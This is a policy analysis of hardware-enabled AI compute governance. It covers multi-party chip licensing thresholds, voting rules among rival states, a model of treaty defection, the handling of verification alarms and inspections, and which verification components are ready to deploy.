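Much of this work goes back to an August 2024 memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*. It proposed that several parties jointly sign updates to a chip's rules and that computations of a certain size require an unexpired license. The chip itself would carry out the checks, so governments would not need chip registries, location tracking or human inspections. The memo set a goal of convincing prototypes by the end of 2025.

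By April 2025, Petrie and colleagues had concluded that this was too ambitious, at least for early versions. A chip can't detect malicious intent, and many safety rules are too vague for it to check automatically. They also argued that nobody could justify fully trusting new devices until they had been widely used, so occasional inspections would probably be necessary. Inspectors would need to know who owned the chips and where they were, which would require the registry that the memo's plan was meant to avoid.

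The original plan would also have prevented future rules from forcing chips to report on their owners. Petrie and colleagues doubted that early versions could do this, because someone would have to define every prohibited kind of rule precisely and write the protection into software that nobody could later change. Without that protection, owners would depend on the approvers to reject any update that made chips report on them.

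Later proposals have not settled how this should work between countries. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues include licensing in their plan for a worldwide "pause button", but acknowledge that some of the hardware is not ready. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that researchers had suggested requiring several jurisdictions to agree before anyone could disable chips remotely, but had not designed such a system in detail.

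## Choosing the approvers and how many must agree

The number of signatures a chip requires affects how often forbidden runs go ahead and how often permitted runs are stopped. If *k* of *n* approvers must sign, wrongly approving a run takes *k* bad signatures, which may come from stolen keys, bribed officials or honest approvers who misread a request. Wrongly refusing one takes *n* − *k* + 1 withheld signatures. Under a 4-of-5 rule, that means four bad signatures or two withheld ones. The two numbers always add up to *n* + 1, so with a fixed group of approvers, raising *k* makes wrong approvals harder but wrong refusals easier.

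### The arithmetic of a quorum

Suppose five approvers decide independently, and each wrongly refuses to sign 10 percent of sound requests. Under a 5-of-5 rule, a sound request passes only if all five sign, which happens 0.9^5 = 59 percent of the time. A 4-of-5 rule also lets through sound requests that exactly one approver refuses, another 5 × 0.9^4 × 0.1 = 33 percent, for a total of 92 percent. Under a 3-of-5 rule, the total is 99 percent.

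If an attacker has a 5 percent chance of gaining control of any given key, the chance of controlling enough keys is about 0.00003 percent under 5-of-5, 0.003 percent under 4-of-5 and 0.12 percent under 3-of-5.

The more licenses a run needs, the more likely it is to be wrongly stopped. The example run of 10^26 operations needs five seven-day licenses. If the approvers decide afresh each week, they grant all five 7 percent of the time under 5-of-5, 65 percent under 4-of-5 and 96 percent under 3-of-5. *Resourced Authority* suggests requiring more support to start an activity than to continue it. With four signatures for the first license and three for each renewal, the run would finish 89 percent of the time. But stopping a run that had started to look dangerous would then take three refusals instead of two. The paper's proposal is for AI agents whose harm people can reverse, and explicitly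 excludes catastrophic harm.

These figures all depend on the approvers being independent. If three of the five are allied governments that always decide together and buy their signing devices from the same supplier, one decision settles all three approvals and one break-in can compromise all three devices.

| Rule | Sound request passes, all independent | Sound request passes, three allied | Attacker has enough keys, all independent | Attacker has enough keys, three share a supplier |
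|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-of-5 | 59% | 73% | 0.00003% | 0.01% |
| 4-of-5 | 92% | 89% | 0.003% | 0.5% |
| 3-of-5 | 99% | 90% | 0.12% | 5% |

If three of the five approvers share a supplier, a wrong approval becomes about 43 times more likely under a 3-of-5 rule. A 4-of-5 rule is then about ten times safer than 3-of-5, because the attacker also needs a key from one of the other two approvers. Under 5-of-5, sound requests pass more often than they would if all five approvers were independent, because the three approve or refuse together. A designer who suspects that three approvers will act together should therefore require at least four signatures, though those three could still block any request.

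Adding independent approvers can reduce both the chance of blocking a sound request and the chance that an attacker controls enough keys to approve a bad one. With the original error rates, a 5-of-9 rule passes 99.9 percent of sound requests, and an attacker has a 0.003 percent chance of controlling enough keys. Ronin also used a 5-of-9 rule, but its keys were not independent.

### Who gets a key

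Key holders help decide how other people may use their chips, so choosing the key holders is a political decision. Few proposals describe in detail how to do it. Of the eight that *How to Catch a GPU* compares, four would have an authority approve training runs beforehand and three include licenses enforced by a chip's firmware. Only the proposal by Harack and colleagues includes both.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a basic arrangement for updating the rules on chips. The approvers are a few major states or blocs, and all of them must sign any change. Each version of the rules expires after a set time, such as three months. If the approvers can't agree on a new version, a smaller number of them, such as a majority, can extend the current one.

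Requiring unanimity prevents a majority of the approvers from turning the rules against one of the others. But a new restriction then needs the consent of the approver least worried about the risk, who in effect decides how much risk everyone accepts. A larger group is more likely to include someone who worries very little about the risk, and takes longer to agree.

A small group of approvers leaves most countries without a key, and those countries may see little reason to cooperate. Aarne and Petrie suggest that smaller states could share one. That key would need its own voting rule. If 20 states shared a key and 11 had to agree to use it, ten of them could block a change that the other ten and all the major powers supported.

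The main alternative is a vote that needs only a majority or supermajority. States could have different numbers of votes, and a multinational company with enough bargaining power might obtain some too. If a change needs 10 of 15 votes, a state needs 6 to block it alone, since that leaves the others with only 9. A state with fewer votes could be outvoted on a rule that slowed down a type of chip used mainly by its own companies, which other states might pass to force it to share its technology. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect major states to insist on enough votes for a veto, which would bring the system back close to unanimity. They also see a case for letting a supermajority overrule a single state, because this could prevent one country from gaining too much power. States might accept such a rule if they didn't know which of them it would eventually restrain.

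### What happens when the approvers disagree

Expiry stops operators from ignoring new rules, but it also requires the approvers to agree on something before the deadline. The table shows what happens when one approver in a group of five objects to a new rule.

| Arrangement | Result of the objection | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| All must sign, and rules never expire | The old rules continue | Operators can ignore later updates |
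| All must sign, and rules expire | All chips stop on the expiry date | One approver can demand concessions |
| The same, but any one approver can extend the old rules | The old rules continue if anyone extends them | One approver can secretly keep using the old rules |
| The same, but three must agree to extend | The old rules continue if three approvers want them to | Three approvers can shut down everyone's chips |
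| Four of five can change the rules | The new rule takes effect | Four approvers can turn the rules against the fifth |

An approver that had secretly found a way around the controls on its own chips would gain the most from a shutdown. It could refuse to sign, wait for its rivals' chips to stop, and carry on alone. Letting a single approver extend the rules would prevent this but create another way to cheat. After all five signed a stricter version, one could secretly sign an extension of the old version for some of its own data centers. The chips there couldn't detect that a newer version existed.

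Requiring three signatures for an extension makes both abuses harder in a group of five, since either one then takes three approvers working together. It works less well in a group of three, where any two could refuse an extension and make demands of the third.

Aarne and Petrie also suggest keeping each approver's private key in a tamper-resistant processor that numbers everything it signs and refuses to sign two conflicting versions. Petrie and Aarne point out in their technical report that an approver can easily prove it signed something by showing the signature, but proving that it did not sign would probably require evidence from every device that holds the key. The processor would address this problem, but how it would work in detail is still a research question.

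How long each version lasts is also a compromise. Aarne and Petrie suggest about one month for the earliest versions, so that approvers can fix mistakes quickly, and longer once the software is stable. The period might need to be shortened again if AI began to change faster than the rules.

Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the head of the technical body can change a computation limit immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it, and the United States or China can veto it. This allows fast action while preserving the veto. It suits emergency restrictions, because an error lasts at most a month. Emergency relaxations are more dangerous, because 30 days would be long enough for the example site to complete a run of 10^26 operations.

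### A guaranteed minimum, and limits on future rules

Disagreement among approvers is less disruptive if chips with expired rules fall back to a permanent baseline of permitted computation instead of stopping. Petrie and colleagues compare this baseline to a bill of rights and describe two kinds of work it could protect.

One exemption is for any computation on a small cluster with a slow connection to the outside. The size limit could match the computing power a malicious group could obtain anyway, so the exemption would add little danger. At the example site's speed, a cluster of 16 accelerators would need almost 500 years to reach 10^26 operations. The connection must be slow because an operator could otherwise link the site's 6,250 such clusters and reach that total in 29 days.

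The other is work that the authorities have permanently approved, such as answering questions with a particular model that has particular safeguards. If approvers cleared most popular models this way, hospitals and businesses could keep using them during a dispute, and only developers would need an operating license. Permanent approval carries a risk, though, because people may discover how to misuse a model long after its release. A state that could permanently approve its own workloads could also get around the international rules.

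With a generous baseline, states might not need a procedure for extending old rules, and some might accept a majority vote instead of a veto. Aarne and Petrie doubt that a major power would accept majority voting if a loss meant giving up frontier research indefinitely. They also expect a baseline to be too difficult for early versions of the technology.

Most limits on future rules, such as a ban on favoring one country over another, are hard to define precisely. A "ratchet", which allows rules only to become more permissive, is easier. The approvers don't force anyone to update, so owners install only the versions that give them more freedom. But then nobody can impose a new restriction when a new danger appears, or make owners install a security fix.

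A ratchet is therefore most useful when the initial rules are very strict. Aarne and Petrie imagine that, after a serious accident, states might ban all workloads above a moderate size and then add exceptions as they learned which ones were safe. But better algorithms could eventually make workloads below the original limit dangerous, and a ratchet would prevent the approvers from lowering the limit.

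### A license from any one of several states

For ordinary chip use, wrongly shutting down a hospital's or university's chips may be a greater concern than wrongly letting them run. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a license from any one of several major states could be enough. Under this 1-of-*n* rule, a chip is disabled only if all *n* states refuse. If one government tried to punish a newspaper or a foreign company by withholding a license, any of the others could provide one.

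If five states each wrongly refuse 10 percent of sound requests, and do so independently, all five would refuse the same request only 0.001 percent of the time. Coordinating their policies would weaken this protection, because one political decision could then produce all five refusals.

The same rule gives almost no protection against a state that wants to break an agreement, because that state can sign for its own laboratories. An attacker also needs to steal only one key. If each of the five keys has a 5 percent chance of being stolen, there is a 23 percent chance that at least one is.

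The example site could therefore sensibly use different thresholds for different decisions. One signature out of five could keep the chips running, and four could approve a training run above 10^26 operations. Changing the rules could require all five, while three could extend the old version. This works only if the chips can distinguish a large training run from other work. The simplest operating licenses don't depend on what the chips compute, so approvers using them would have to choose a single threshold for everything.

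### A mutual veto over frontier training

A veto over the largest training runs would give each major power control over the others' progress in AI. Aarne and Petrie present such a veto as one way to preserve the balance of power. In the simplest version, each bloc can disable much of the others' AI computing by withholding operating licenses. A narrower version covers only training runs that advance the frontier, or large new deployments of existing models. The narrower version would interfere less with ordinary work but would be harder to build.

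They don't expect states to use the veto often. Its main purpose is to give lagging states some leverage when they ask the leader to slow down or share its technology. They liken it to a proposal by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang in which states deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage one another's projects, though withholding a signature would be a less violent threat.

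If an agreement capped only computation, a country with more chips could still use AI systems to find better algorithms, then use those algorithms to build better AI systems. If its lead kept growing, the countries behind would lose the economic and military strength that gave them a voice in the negotiations. Those countries therefore have reason to ask for a veto early.

A leading state would probably prefer to promise something narrower, such as not developing technology that could disable other countries' nuclear deterrents. Aarne and Petrie think such a promise would be extremely hard to verify in the long run, because inspectors might have to monitor the country's entire research system to find weapons that nobody had yet imagined.

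The case against a veto is that a state may have good reasons to refuse every request. Each blocked run helps a country that is far behind to catch up, however safe the run would have been. The 10 percent refusal rate used above would then be far too low. A government could also demand unrelated trade concessions in return for its approval. One way to limit the damage is to apply the veto only to chips used for research and let all others fall back to the baseline. A deadlock would then delay new models without interrupting the services people already use.

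In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) describes a favorable scenario for enforcement in which signatories hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure. For his own analysis, he assumes that states don't have such a system and comply mainly to protect their reputations. He warns that a state is more likely to break an agreement that leaves it too little sovereignty, particularly since governments may change their minds about AI faster than other subjects. He recommends a fixed initial period, during which a new organization works out the conditions for resuming development, and a right to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances.

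Finke suggests four months' notice for withdrawal. The fastest-built frontier data center so far took about that long, and members need time to respond if a country outside the agreement starts building one. The notice period would have to fit the lifetime of the rules on the chips. If the rules last three months and the other approvers stop signing as soon as a state gives notice, the state's chips will stop at least a month before it is legally free to leave. If they keep signing, the state can continue approved work while it prepares to go. A right to withdraw is worth little to a state whose chips still need its rivals' signatures, so a treaty that includes both withdrawal and shared keys needs to specify whether the other approvers will keep signing during the notice period.

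### Blocking or only reporting

An agreement need not give anyone the power to block chips. Instead, the chips or the inspectors can report whether each side is complying, and a state that finds a violation can respond with measures such as imposing sanctions or resuming its own restricted work.

Blocking is more useful against groups that don't fear punishment, such as terrorists, or that can resist it, such as powerful states. It also makes commitments last, because a new government can't remove the controls on its chips just by leaving the treaty. A state that makes its own chips could still leave gradually by producing new ones without the controls, but other members would have time to react.

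Reporting gives governments less power to abuse. Aarne and Petrie note that a chip's owner always knows what is being reported and can refuse an illegal demand, though refusing may have consequences. Reporting also works better for rules that a chip can't check automatically.

Petrie and colleagues describe a middle course called a binding commitment, in which the owner voluntarily locks its own chips into a set of rules for a fixed time. The owner can't undo the commitment early, and others can verify that it exists. Two rivals could make matching commitments without either holding a key to the other's data centers. They could renew the commitments well before they expired, so that a missed renewal would serve as a warning. They could also take turns committing a small share of their chips, so that neither had to commit all of them first.

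### A model of when states would cheat

Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to examine whether two rival states would keep an agreement. Each can comply or secretly defect, and once one side detects a defection, both race to develop AI. If both comply, each receives a value of 1. The winner of a race receives *W*, while the loser receives 0. There is also a probability *r* that the race ends in a catastrophe, such as a major war or loss of control over AI, in which case both receive 0. If *q* is the first defector's chance of winning a race that avoids catastrophe, defection doesn't pay as long as

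*W × (1 − r) × q < 1*.

They assume that winning is worth at most 1.5 times as much as the status quo and that the risk of catastrophe is at least 10 percent. The agreement is then stable if *q* is below 1 / (1.5 × 0.9), or 74 percent, which they round to 75 in the main text. The main text also says winning is worth *at least* 1.5 times as much, but this appears to be a slip, since the appendix uses at most 1.5 and a larger prize would make cheating more attractive.

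| Value of winning | Risk of catastrophe | Stable if the first defector's chance of winning is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 5% | 70% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 74% |
| 2 | 10% | 56% |
| 2 | 33% | 75% |
| 3 | 10% | 37% |

The 10 percent figure draws on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, who gave a median estimate of at least 5 percent for the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Aarne and Petrie argue that the risk would be higher without international coordination, and that states would be unlikely to negotiate such an agreement if they thought the risk was low.

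The value assigned to winning, *W*, is much harder to justify. Aarne and Petrie estimate that *W* would be between 2 and 10 if states valued territory and resources in proportion to their size. At a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, any *W* above about 2.2 makes defection worthwhile, even if the defector has only a 50 percent chance of winning. The favorable result therefore depends on governments caring much less about additional power than about keeping what they have.

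The model also assumes that losing to a rival is as bad as a catastrophe. If losing were worth 0.3 instead of 0, the 74 percent limit would fall to 68 percent, because a country would have less to lose by racing. A country that is already ahead may not want to join. With an 80 percent chance of winning, it would value the race at 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08, slightly more than the agreement. It would join only if the others offered concessions to make up the difference, or if it put the risk of catastrophe above about 17 percent.

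Aarne and Petrie use the model to argue that an agreement based on reporting alone would probably be more stable than one that blocks chips. Under a reporting agreement, a state that discovers cheating can respond at once because its own chips are unrestricted, which keeps the cheater's advantage small. Under a blocking agreement, a state that had secretly learned to bypass the controls could advance while its rival's chips were still locked. If that raised the first defector's chance of winning from 60 to 80 percent, the value of cheating would rise from 0.81 to 1.08, and the agreement would no longer be stable.

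That comparison assumes the bypass works. A state that tries and fails gains no lead, so better chip protection would weaken the argument. Reporting also leaves large amounts of unrestricted computing power that both sides could turn to dangerous work as soon as the agreement collapsed. In the model, this danger makes states less willing to cheat, but it would also make a collapse worse.

Blocking would be safer than reporting if a few hours of forbidden computation could do catastrophic harm or give one side a decisive advantage, because a report would arrive too late. Aarne and Petrie did not consider this plausible in 2025, provided that reports arrived almost immediately.

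## Handling alarms, disputes and refusals

Whether an agreement blocks chips or only reports on them, the parties have to decide what a failed check means. A mismatched hash could result from cheating, a failed disk or a software bug. Cankaya calls the difficulty of telling these apart the attribution problem. Detection loses much of its deterrent effect if operators who cheat can pass off every mismatch as a malfunction, but false alarms will soon destroy the agreement if inspectors treat every malfunction as a violation.

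### Four kinds of failure

| Event | What it proves | Innocent causes | Who acts next |
|---|---|---|---|
| A record is missing or doesn't match its commitment | The operator failed to keep or produce the record | Disk failure, mistaken deletion | The operator looks for another copy |
| A re-run gives a different result | The declared computation, as described, didn't produce the recorded output | Wrong settings in the record, a software or hardware fault | The operator corrects the settings, and the auditing computers try again |
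| The auditing computers disagree | At least one of them is faulty or dishonest | Rounding differences, a bug | Both parties examine the computers, starting with the odd one out |
| An approver withholds a signature | Nothing about the site | A lost key, a broken connection, an honest doubt | The approver gives a reason |

A missing record should itself count as a violation, because otherwise a party could hide cheating by losing the incriminating records. Baker and colleagues suggest a similar rule for a party that refuses to cooperate. The agreement could define refusal as a procedural violation, and inspectors could presume that the party is hiding a substantive violation, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation.

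When a record is missing, someone other than the operator may have lost it. Some AI companies let customers opt out of having their data stored, and Baker and colleagues suggest that large customers could keep their own logs and submit them on request. They also suggest keeping records for as little as a few days when checks find nothing wrong. An alarm should therefore stop the deletion of all records from the same machines, or evidence may disappear during the investigation.

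Re-runs can differ for many reasons. Models often choose words partly at random, so the operator has to record the starting number, or seed, of the random number generator. Some models route each request to one of several specialized parts, and the choice can depend on the other requests in the batch, in which case auditors have to repeat the whole batch.

Stray memory errors are a much less plausible excuse. Baker and colleagues cite two studies, one of which found at most about one such error per billion hours of a device's operation, and the other at most about 30. At the higher rate, a one-second computation on one device has about a 1 in 120 billion chance of an error. An accelerator contains many memory devices, but even with a hundred, the chance is about 1 in a billion. A defective chip can make mistakes far more often, but they will all come from that chip.

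### Why counting alarms is not enough

Suppose an honest operator's equipment fails 0.1 percent of checks. In 3,000 checks it will produce three alarms on average, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.999^3000, or 95 percent. An operator with perfect equipment who breaks the rules in 0.1 percent of its workloads will also produce three alarms on average. At the example site that would mean 8.5 million forbidden requests a day, and inspectors couldn't distinguish them from faults by the number of alarms alone.

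The parties can agree beforehand on a fault allowance, which is the number of alarms they will tolerate before suspecting the whole site. The table compares a site with only honest faults to one with the same faults that also cheats in 0.1 percent of its workloads.

| Checks | Alarms allowed | Chance that the honest site exceeds the allowance | Chance that the cheating site exceeds it |
|---|---|---|---|
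| 3,000 | 7 | 1.2% | 26% |
| 30,000 | 45 | 0.4% | 97% |

More checks make the allowance much more useful, and one accelerator could repeat 30,000 typical requests in only about eight hours. But the parties have to know how often faults occur when the operator is honest. Cankaya would test the system beforehand to find the typical false alarms and their causes. An operator could cause extra faults during these tests to get a generous allowance, so the inspecting party should run the same tests on its own equipment.

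An allowance is also no reason to dismiss individual alarms. A cheater with perfect equipment could break the rules in 0.1 percent of workloads and stay within the allowance almost every time. Someone still has to look into each alarm, and the easiest way to start is to repeat the check.

If random faults in the auditing computers cause the alarms, an honest record will fail twice in a row only one time in a million. Three alarms that all recur on a second run therefore need another explanation. They don't yet prove cheating, because an error in the original computation may have made the recorded output wrong, in which case every correct re-run will differ from it.

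Auditors can test some of these explanations. If rerunning the work with a different batch size reproduces the output exactly, the operator kept poor records but ran the declared model. Auditors can also look at where the alarms come from. The example site has about 390 pods, so the chance that three unrelated faults would all fall in the same pod is about 1 in 150,000.

Further checks can then focus on that pod. If it is responsible for all the violations, and violations make up 0.1 percent of the site's workloads, about 39 percent of the pod's workloads break the rules. Twenty checks there would produce about eight alarms, whereas honest faults at the usual rate would have only a 2 percent chance of producing any. A defective server could also produce eight alarms, so the next step is to examine the hardware.

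The inspecting party's auditing computer needs its own, stricter limit on faults, because deliberate faults can leak data. Without memory wipes, seven spoiled checks out of 3,000 could convey about 68 bits, more than half of a 128-bit encryption key. Cankaya leaves open how much leakage from failures and retries would be acceptable.

### From a repeated check to a suspension

A request for clarification may resolve an alarm. Baker and colleagues note that studies of arms control recommend a permanent commission of experts from both sides to deal with ambiguities promptly. If the commission can't explain the alarm, the investigation could go through five stages, each of which exposes more or costs more than the last.

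| Stage | What happens | What it newly exposes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Repeat the check | The auditing computers run the record again, along with others from the same machines | Which records are in dispute, and up to one bit for each withheld verdict |
| 2. Examine the hardware jointly | Both sides test the suspect server or auditing computer at the site | The equipment's type, condition and fault history |
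| 3. Open a further compartment | The auditing environment gives a longer answer, or selected people read the record | Anything from the type of workload to code and customer data |
| 4. Hold a short-notice inspection | Inspectors check the chips, cables and seals around the suspect machines | The layout of that part of the site and the work going on there |
| 5. Suspend licenses | Approvers stop renewing the site's compute licenses | Which customers and services depend on the site |

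Examining the hardware of a suspect auditing computer is difficult because its memory may contain both evidence of the fault and a customer's secrets. The two sides can wipe the memory and feed in the same record again. A stray memory error won't recur, but a fault programmed to respond to that record will. An ordinary bug may also recur, so if the fault recurs, someone has to read the program.

Opening a further compartment is the most delicate stage. A longer answer from the auditing environment can resolve more doubts, but Baker and colleagues warn that even a few kilobytes could leak an algorithm or small amounts of customer data. When people have to read the records, Baker and colleagues would start with the operator's own employees, some of whom may already have access through a whistleblower program. Foreign inspectors would read the code only as a last resort.

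A short-notice inspection can reveal a bypassed tap or an undeclared chip, but it can't recover a workload that left no record. In a dispute, it is mainly useful for testing the operator's explanation. If the operator blames a broken switch, for example, inspectors can check whether the switch exists and is broken.

Suspending the site is the most expensive response, though it reveals the least about the workload. Baker and colleagues reserve a shutdown during an investigation for extreme cases. At their assumed rental price of $2 an hour for an H100, stopping the example site would cost $4.8 million a day. A milder measure is to replace the seven-day license with daily ones while the investigation continues. Customers would keep their service, and the site could perform only 3.5 × 10^24 operations before the approvers decided again.

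The stages need deadlines, because a forbidden run at the example site can finish in 29 days. If the parties allowed one day for repeating checks, three for the hardware, four for the further compartment and six for the inspection, the approvers would decide on a suspension after 14 days. By then a run that began on the day of the alarm would be almost half complete.

The parties also have to settle who can start each stage. The auditing computers could begin the first automatically, and exceeding the fault allowance could trigger the second. Opening a further compartment requires the operator's cooperation, so a refusal could be grounds for an inspection. But under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, either the United States or China could block that inspection. A suspension may require no joint decision, since under a 4-of-5 rule any two approvers can stop a site by not signing. Unless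 the agreement forbids it, governments may skip the inspection and go straight to suspension, the harshest measure.

Existing proposals leave most of the process for handling alarms, disputes and refusals undefined. Cankaya wants a procedure that always ends by attributing the alarm to either a technical error or malice, but treats the investigation as partly political and outside the scope of the design. Baker and colleagues list increasingly severe options without specifying thresholds, deadlines or decision-makers. Neither they nor Scher and Thiergart cover enforcement in general.

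Cankaya's goal may also be unattainable. A memory error during the original run may leave no trace, so some alarms will remain unexplained however long the parties investigate. Baker and colleagues suggest imposing part of a penalty in ambiguous cases, or the whole penalty with some probability. This would discourage a state from building up a serious violation out of many small, deniable ones. Such penalties would sometimes fall on honest operators too, so they should apply only to alarms beyond the fault allowance.

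### Chips reported lost

A government could also break an agreement by reporting chips as lost and moving them to a secret data center. Aarne and Petrie point out that such a report is plausible only if chips sometimes do go missing, so reducing ordinary losses makes it less credible.

Suppose a country has a million accelerators. If losing 1 percent a year is normal, the country can hide 10,000 a year, enough to reach 10^26 operations in 289 days. If normal losses are 0.1 percent, it can hide only 1,000 a year, which would need eight years. But missing chips can accumulate, so inspectors have to track the total number missing over several years as well as the annual rate.

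Aarne and Petrie suggest several ways to keep losses low and make them easier to check. Owners could send failed devices to a trusted facility for destruction instead of just reporting them as scrapped. Chips could verify their approximate location and log when they were switched on and off, and owners would have to explain any gaps in the log. These measures would not prove what happened to a chip that is already lost.

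Compute licenses can make it less important to know whether missing chips were really lost. If approvers refuse to license the missing chips, an owner who really has lost them can show that nobody else can use them for long. In Petrie's design, a chip that someone unplugs and moves also arrives with no allowance left.

This works only if the approvers can withhold licenses from the missing chips. Most nonces don't identify the chip that produced them, so an operator could mix requests from missing chips with the others. The approvers can counter this by limiting the total number of licenses. If 1,000 of the example site's chips are missing, the approvers sign only 99,000 licenses. An operator who passed some of those licenses to the missing chips would have to leave the same number of chips idle at the site, where inspectors could notice them. Blocks that put an identification number in the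 nonce would let the approvers refuse individual chips.

Denying licenses doesn't stop a state from using older chips that run without them, or chips whose security blocks it has learned to defeat. A state might report chips as lost so that it can practice defeating the blocks in a laboratory. The approvers should therefore treat an unusual number of losses as an alarm, even when every missing chip is unlicensed.

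### Refusal as political pressure

When an approver doesn't sign, the others can't tell why from the missing signature alone. The approver may have lost its key, found a real problem or decided to punish the applicant over a trade dispute. An agreement could require approvers who refuse to send a signed statement within a fixed time, giving their reason and the evidence that would change their decision. The other approvers could then examine that reason, and silence would suggest a technical fault or a breach of procedure.

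An approver that refuses a request for political reasons can invent a technical reason, but a pattern may emerge over time. If an approver wrongly refused 10 percent of sound requests at random, it would have about a 1 in 600 chance of refusing five or more of one country's ten sound requests. The country could use such a record to ask for an independent review. The record still wouldn't prove bad faith, because the approver may sincerely distrust the country, and the approver and the country may disagree about which requests were sound.

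Pressure from approvers can be legitimate. Aarne and Petrie note that some could see value in letting a group of approvers block the system to demand safer practices or a fairer distribution of benefits. The parties could permit refusals on grounds listed in the agreement and reject demands about anything else, such as tariffs. But the chips only check the number of signatures, so a review that finds a refusal improper can't release the license. The chips can keep running during the dispute only if the voting rules allow it, for example by letting a smaller number of approvers extend existing permissions.

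### An inspector suspected of leaking

An inspected party that discovers a rival has its secrets also faces the attribution problem, because the leak could have come from an inspector, a monitoring device, a hacker or one of its own employees.

After a suspected leak, monitoring devices are the easiest to investigate, because the inspected party already has a copy of everything they send over the official link, whereas it has no record of what inspectors remember. Access logs can narrow the search, especially when inspectors are divided into compartments. If the network team were the only inspectors who saw a leaked cabling plan, nobody needs to investigate the inspectors who counted chips. But the operator's engineers saw the plan too, so the logs can rarely prove that an inspector leaked it.

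An agreement therefore needs a response to accusations against inspectors that doesn't depend on proof. The inspected party could have the right to exclude a few inspectors a year without giving a reason. Without a limit, an operator could remove every inspector who was good at the job. The inspecting party would send replacements, and the inspection would continue in the meantime. If an accusation could halt the inspection, an operator with something to hide would have a strong incentive to make one.

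Cankaya's only precaution against compromised inspectors is to use mixed teams whose members watch each other, with no procedure for a suspected leak. Baker and colleagues' stages for ambiguous findings deal only with suspicions against the inspected party. Neither proposal covers who would investigate an inspector or what compensation a company would get for stolen secrets. An investigator would have to learn the secret to trace it, so the inquiry would need its own compartment. The inspecting government couldn't run the inquiry because it may have ordered the theft, and the inspected party could use the inquiry to discredit an honest inspector. A panel from countries with no stake in the site would be more credible, but the company would then have to reveal its secret to yet another group.

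## What can be deployed now and what is missing

Governments could start counting chips and stationing inspectors at data centers within a year. Engineers could build network taps and auditing environments from existing parts, but nobody has tested a complete system against a hostile state. Nobody yet makes a chip that requires signatures from several rival states before it runs.

| Component | Readiness | Time needed | Cost |
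|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations, counts, seals, cameras, resident inspectors | Usable now | Under a year to set up a chip register | Mostly wages |
| Network taps and auditing environments | Buildable, but untested against states | Weeks or months is the design goal | Under 10% of the monitored hardware, ideally under 1%, is the design goal |
| Added processors and enclosures | In development | 2 to 4 years | Unknown |
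| Chips with built-in licensing | Designs only | 3.7 to 7.9 years | Unknown |

### Counts, seals and inspectors

The evidence for the first row comes from decades of nuclear inspections. The proposals for AI also largely agree on it. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten) compares eight of them, of which seven include on-site inspectors and five include tamper-proof cameras.

They also argue that, as a reliable last resort, inspectors at any monitored site can have the power cut and check that it stays off. This could provide a crude form of threshold authorization without special chips. Suppose inspectors sealed the power supply to 80,000 of the example site's accelerators until enough approvers had signed. The other 20,000 would need 145 days to reach 10^26 operations, compared with 29 days for the whole site. The operator could break the seals, but resident inspectors would notice.

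Sixty resident inspectors earning $130,000 each would cost $7.8 million a year in wages. If each accelerator rents for $2 an hour, as Baker and colleagues assume, the site's accelerators would bring in about $1.75 billion a year. The wages would be less than half a percent of that. The main limitation is that inspectors alone can't tell what the chips compute.

### Taps and auditing environments

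Network taps are the more mature of the two. Besides the stock exchange's devices, Cankaya cites an interception probe that connects to the networks of roughly 100 American telecom providers. Researchers have mostly solved the problem of hashing traffic at full network speed, but Cankaya knows of no commercial product that does it for this purpose.

A tap also needs a filter that removes messages hidden in the timing and headers of packets. Researchers at Rice University built one, NetWarden, by reprogramming a commercial network switch. A treaty would probably require simpler, fixed-function hardware, which nobody has made. Taps for the fast internal links that carry training traffic are less developed. The engineering firm Amodo Design is still testing whether simple optical splitters work at those speeds.

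The evidence for auditing environments is weaker. A research prototype called SAFER PATH tested similar cross-checking, but it used 30 identical processor cores on a single chip, so it did not test the benefit of using different suppliers. Cankaya also lists unsolved practical problems, such as how to securely install and power the computers. Existing high-security power filters are made in small numbers and tested mostly by hand, so a large site might have to wait for them.

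Cankaya's figures for cost and time are targets, and nobody has measured the actual cost or time at a working site. If each accelerator at the example site cost $40,000, including its share of the servers and network, the hardware would cost $4 billion. The upper cost target would allow $400 million for verification. The lower target would allow $40 million, or about $100,000 per pod for taps, sensors and a share of the auditing environment.

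Cankaya's estimate for the taps assumes that total traffic is at most about 100 times customer traffic, but the actual ratio at AI data centers is still unknown. If it were 1,000, a month of stored records at the example site would take up 2,550 petabytes instead of 255.

### New chips and better proofs

Petrie and Aarne's estimates imply that if manufacturers began redesigning their chips in December 2026, licensed chips would replace older ones in frontier AI between mid-2030 and late 2034. Firmware licenses could arrive sooner but would be weaker.

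Cankaya would give low priority to developing complex chips that two rivals can both trust. Cankaya argues that arms control researchers have tried to build mutually trusted electronics for three decades and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. This is a strong objection to trusting a whole accelerator, but it applies less to Petrie's security blocks, which are far simpler.

Zero-knowledge proofs work on existing chips, but they need more research before they can cover the largest models. An early system called ZKML took about an hour on 128 processor cores, with a terabyte of memory, to prove one calculation by a model with 81 million parameters. The later zkLLM is much faster, even with far larger models, but proofs of large training runs are not yet feasible.

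### Chips outside the system

Both mechanisms cover only chips inside the system, because inspectors can't check a site they don't know about and approvers can't withhold a license from a chip that doesn't need one.

Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably find data centers above about 10 megawatts, which is roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, and may miss smaller ones. A site of that size usually has cooling towers, which look out of place on a small building. The cooling equipment for 1,000 H100-equivalents resembles that of a hospital or supermarket, and a cluster of 100 fits in a 12-meter container.

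The 10-megawatt figure rests on one analysis, a 2025 classifier by Joshua Clymer. It recognized every data center above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. Four is a very small sample, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But the figure also assumes that the owner isn't trying to hide the data center.

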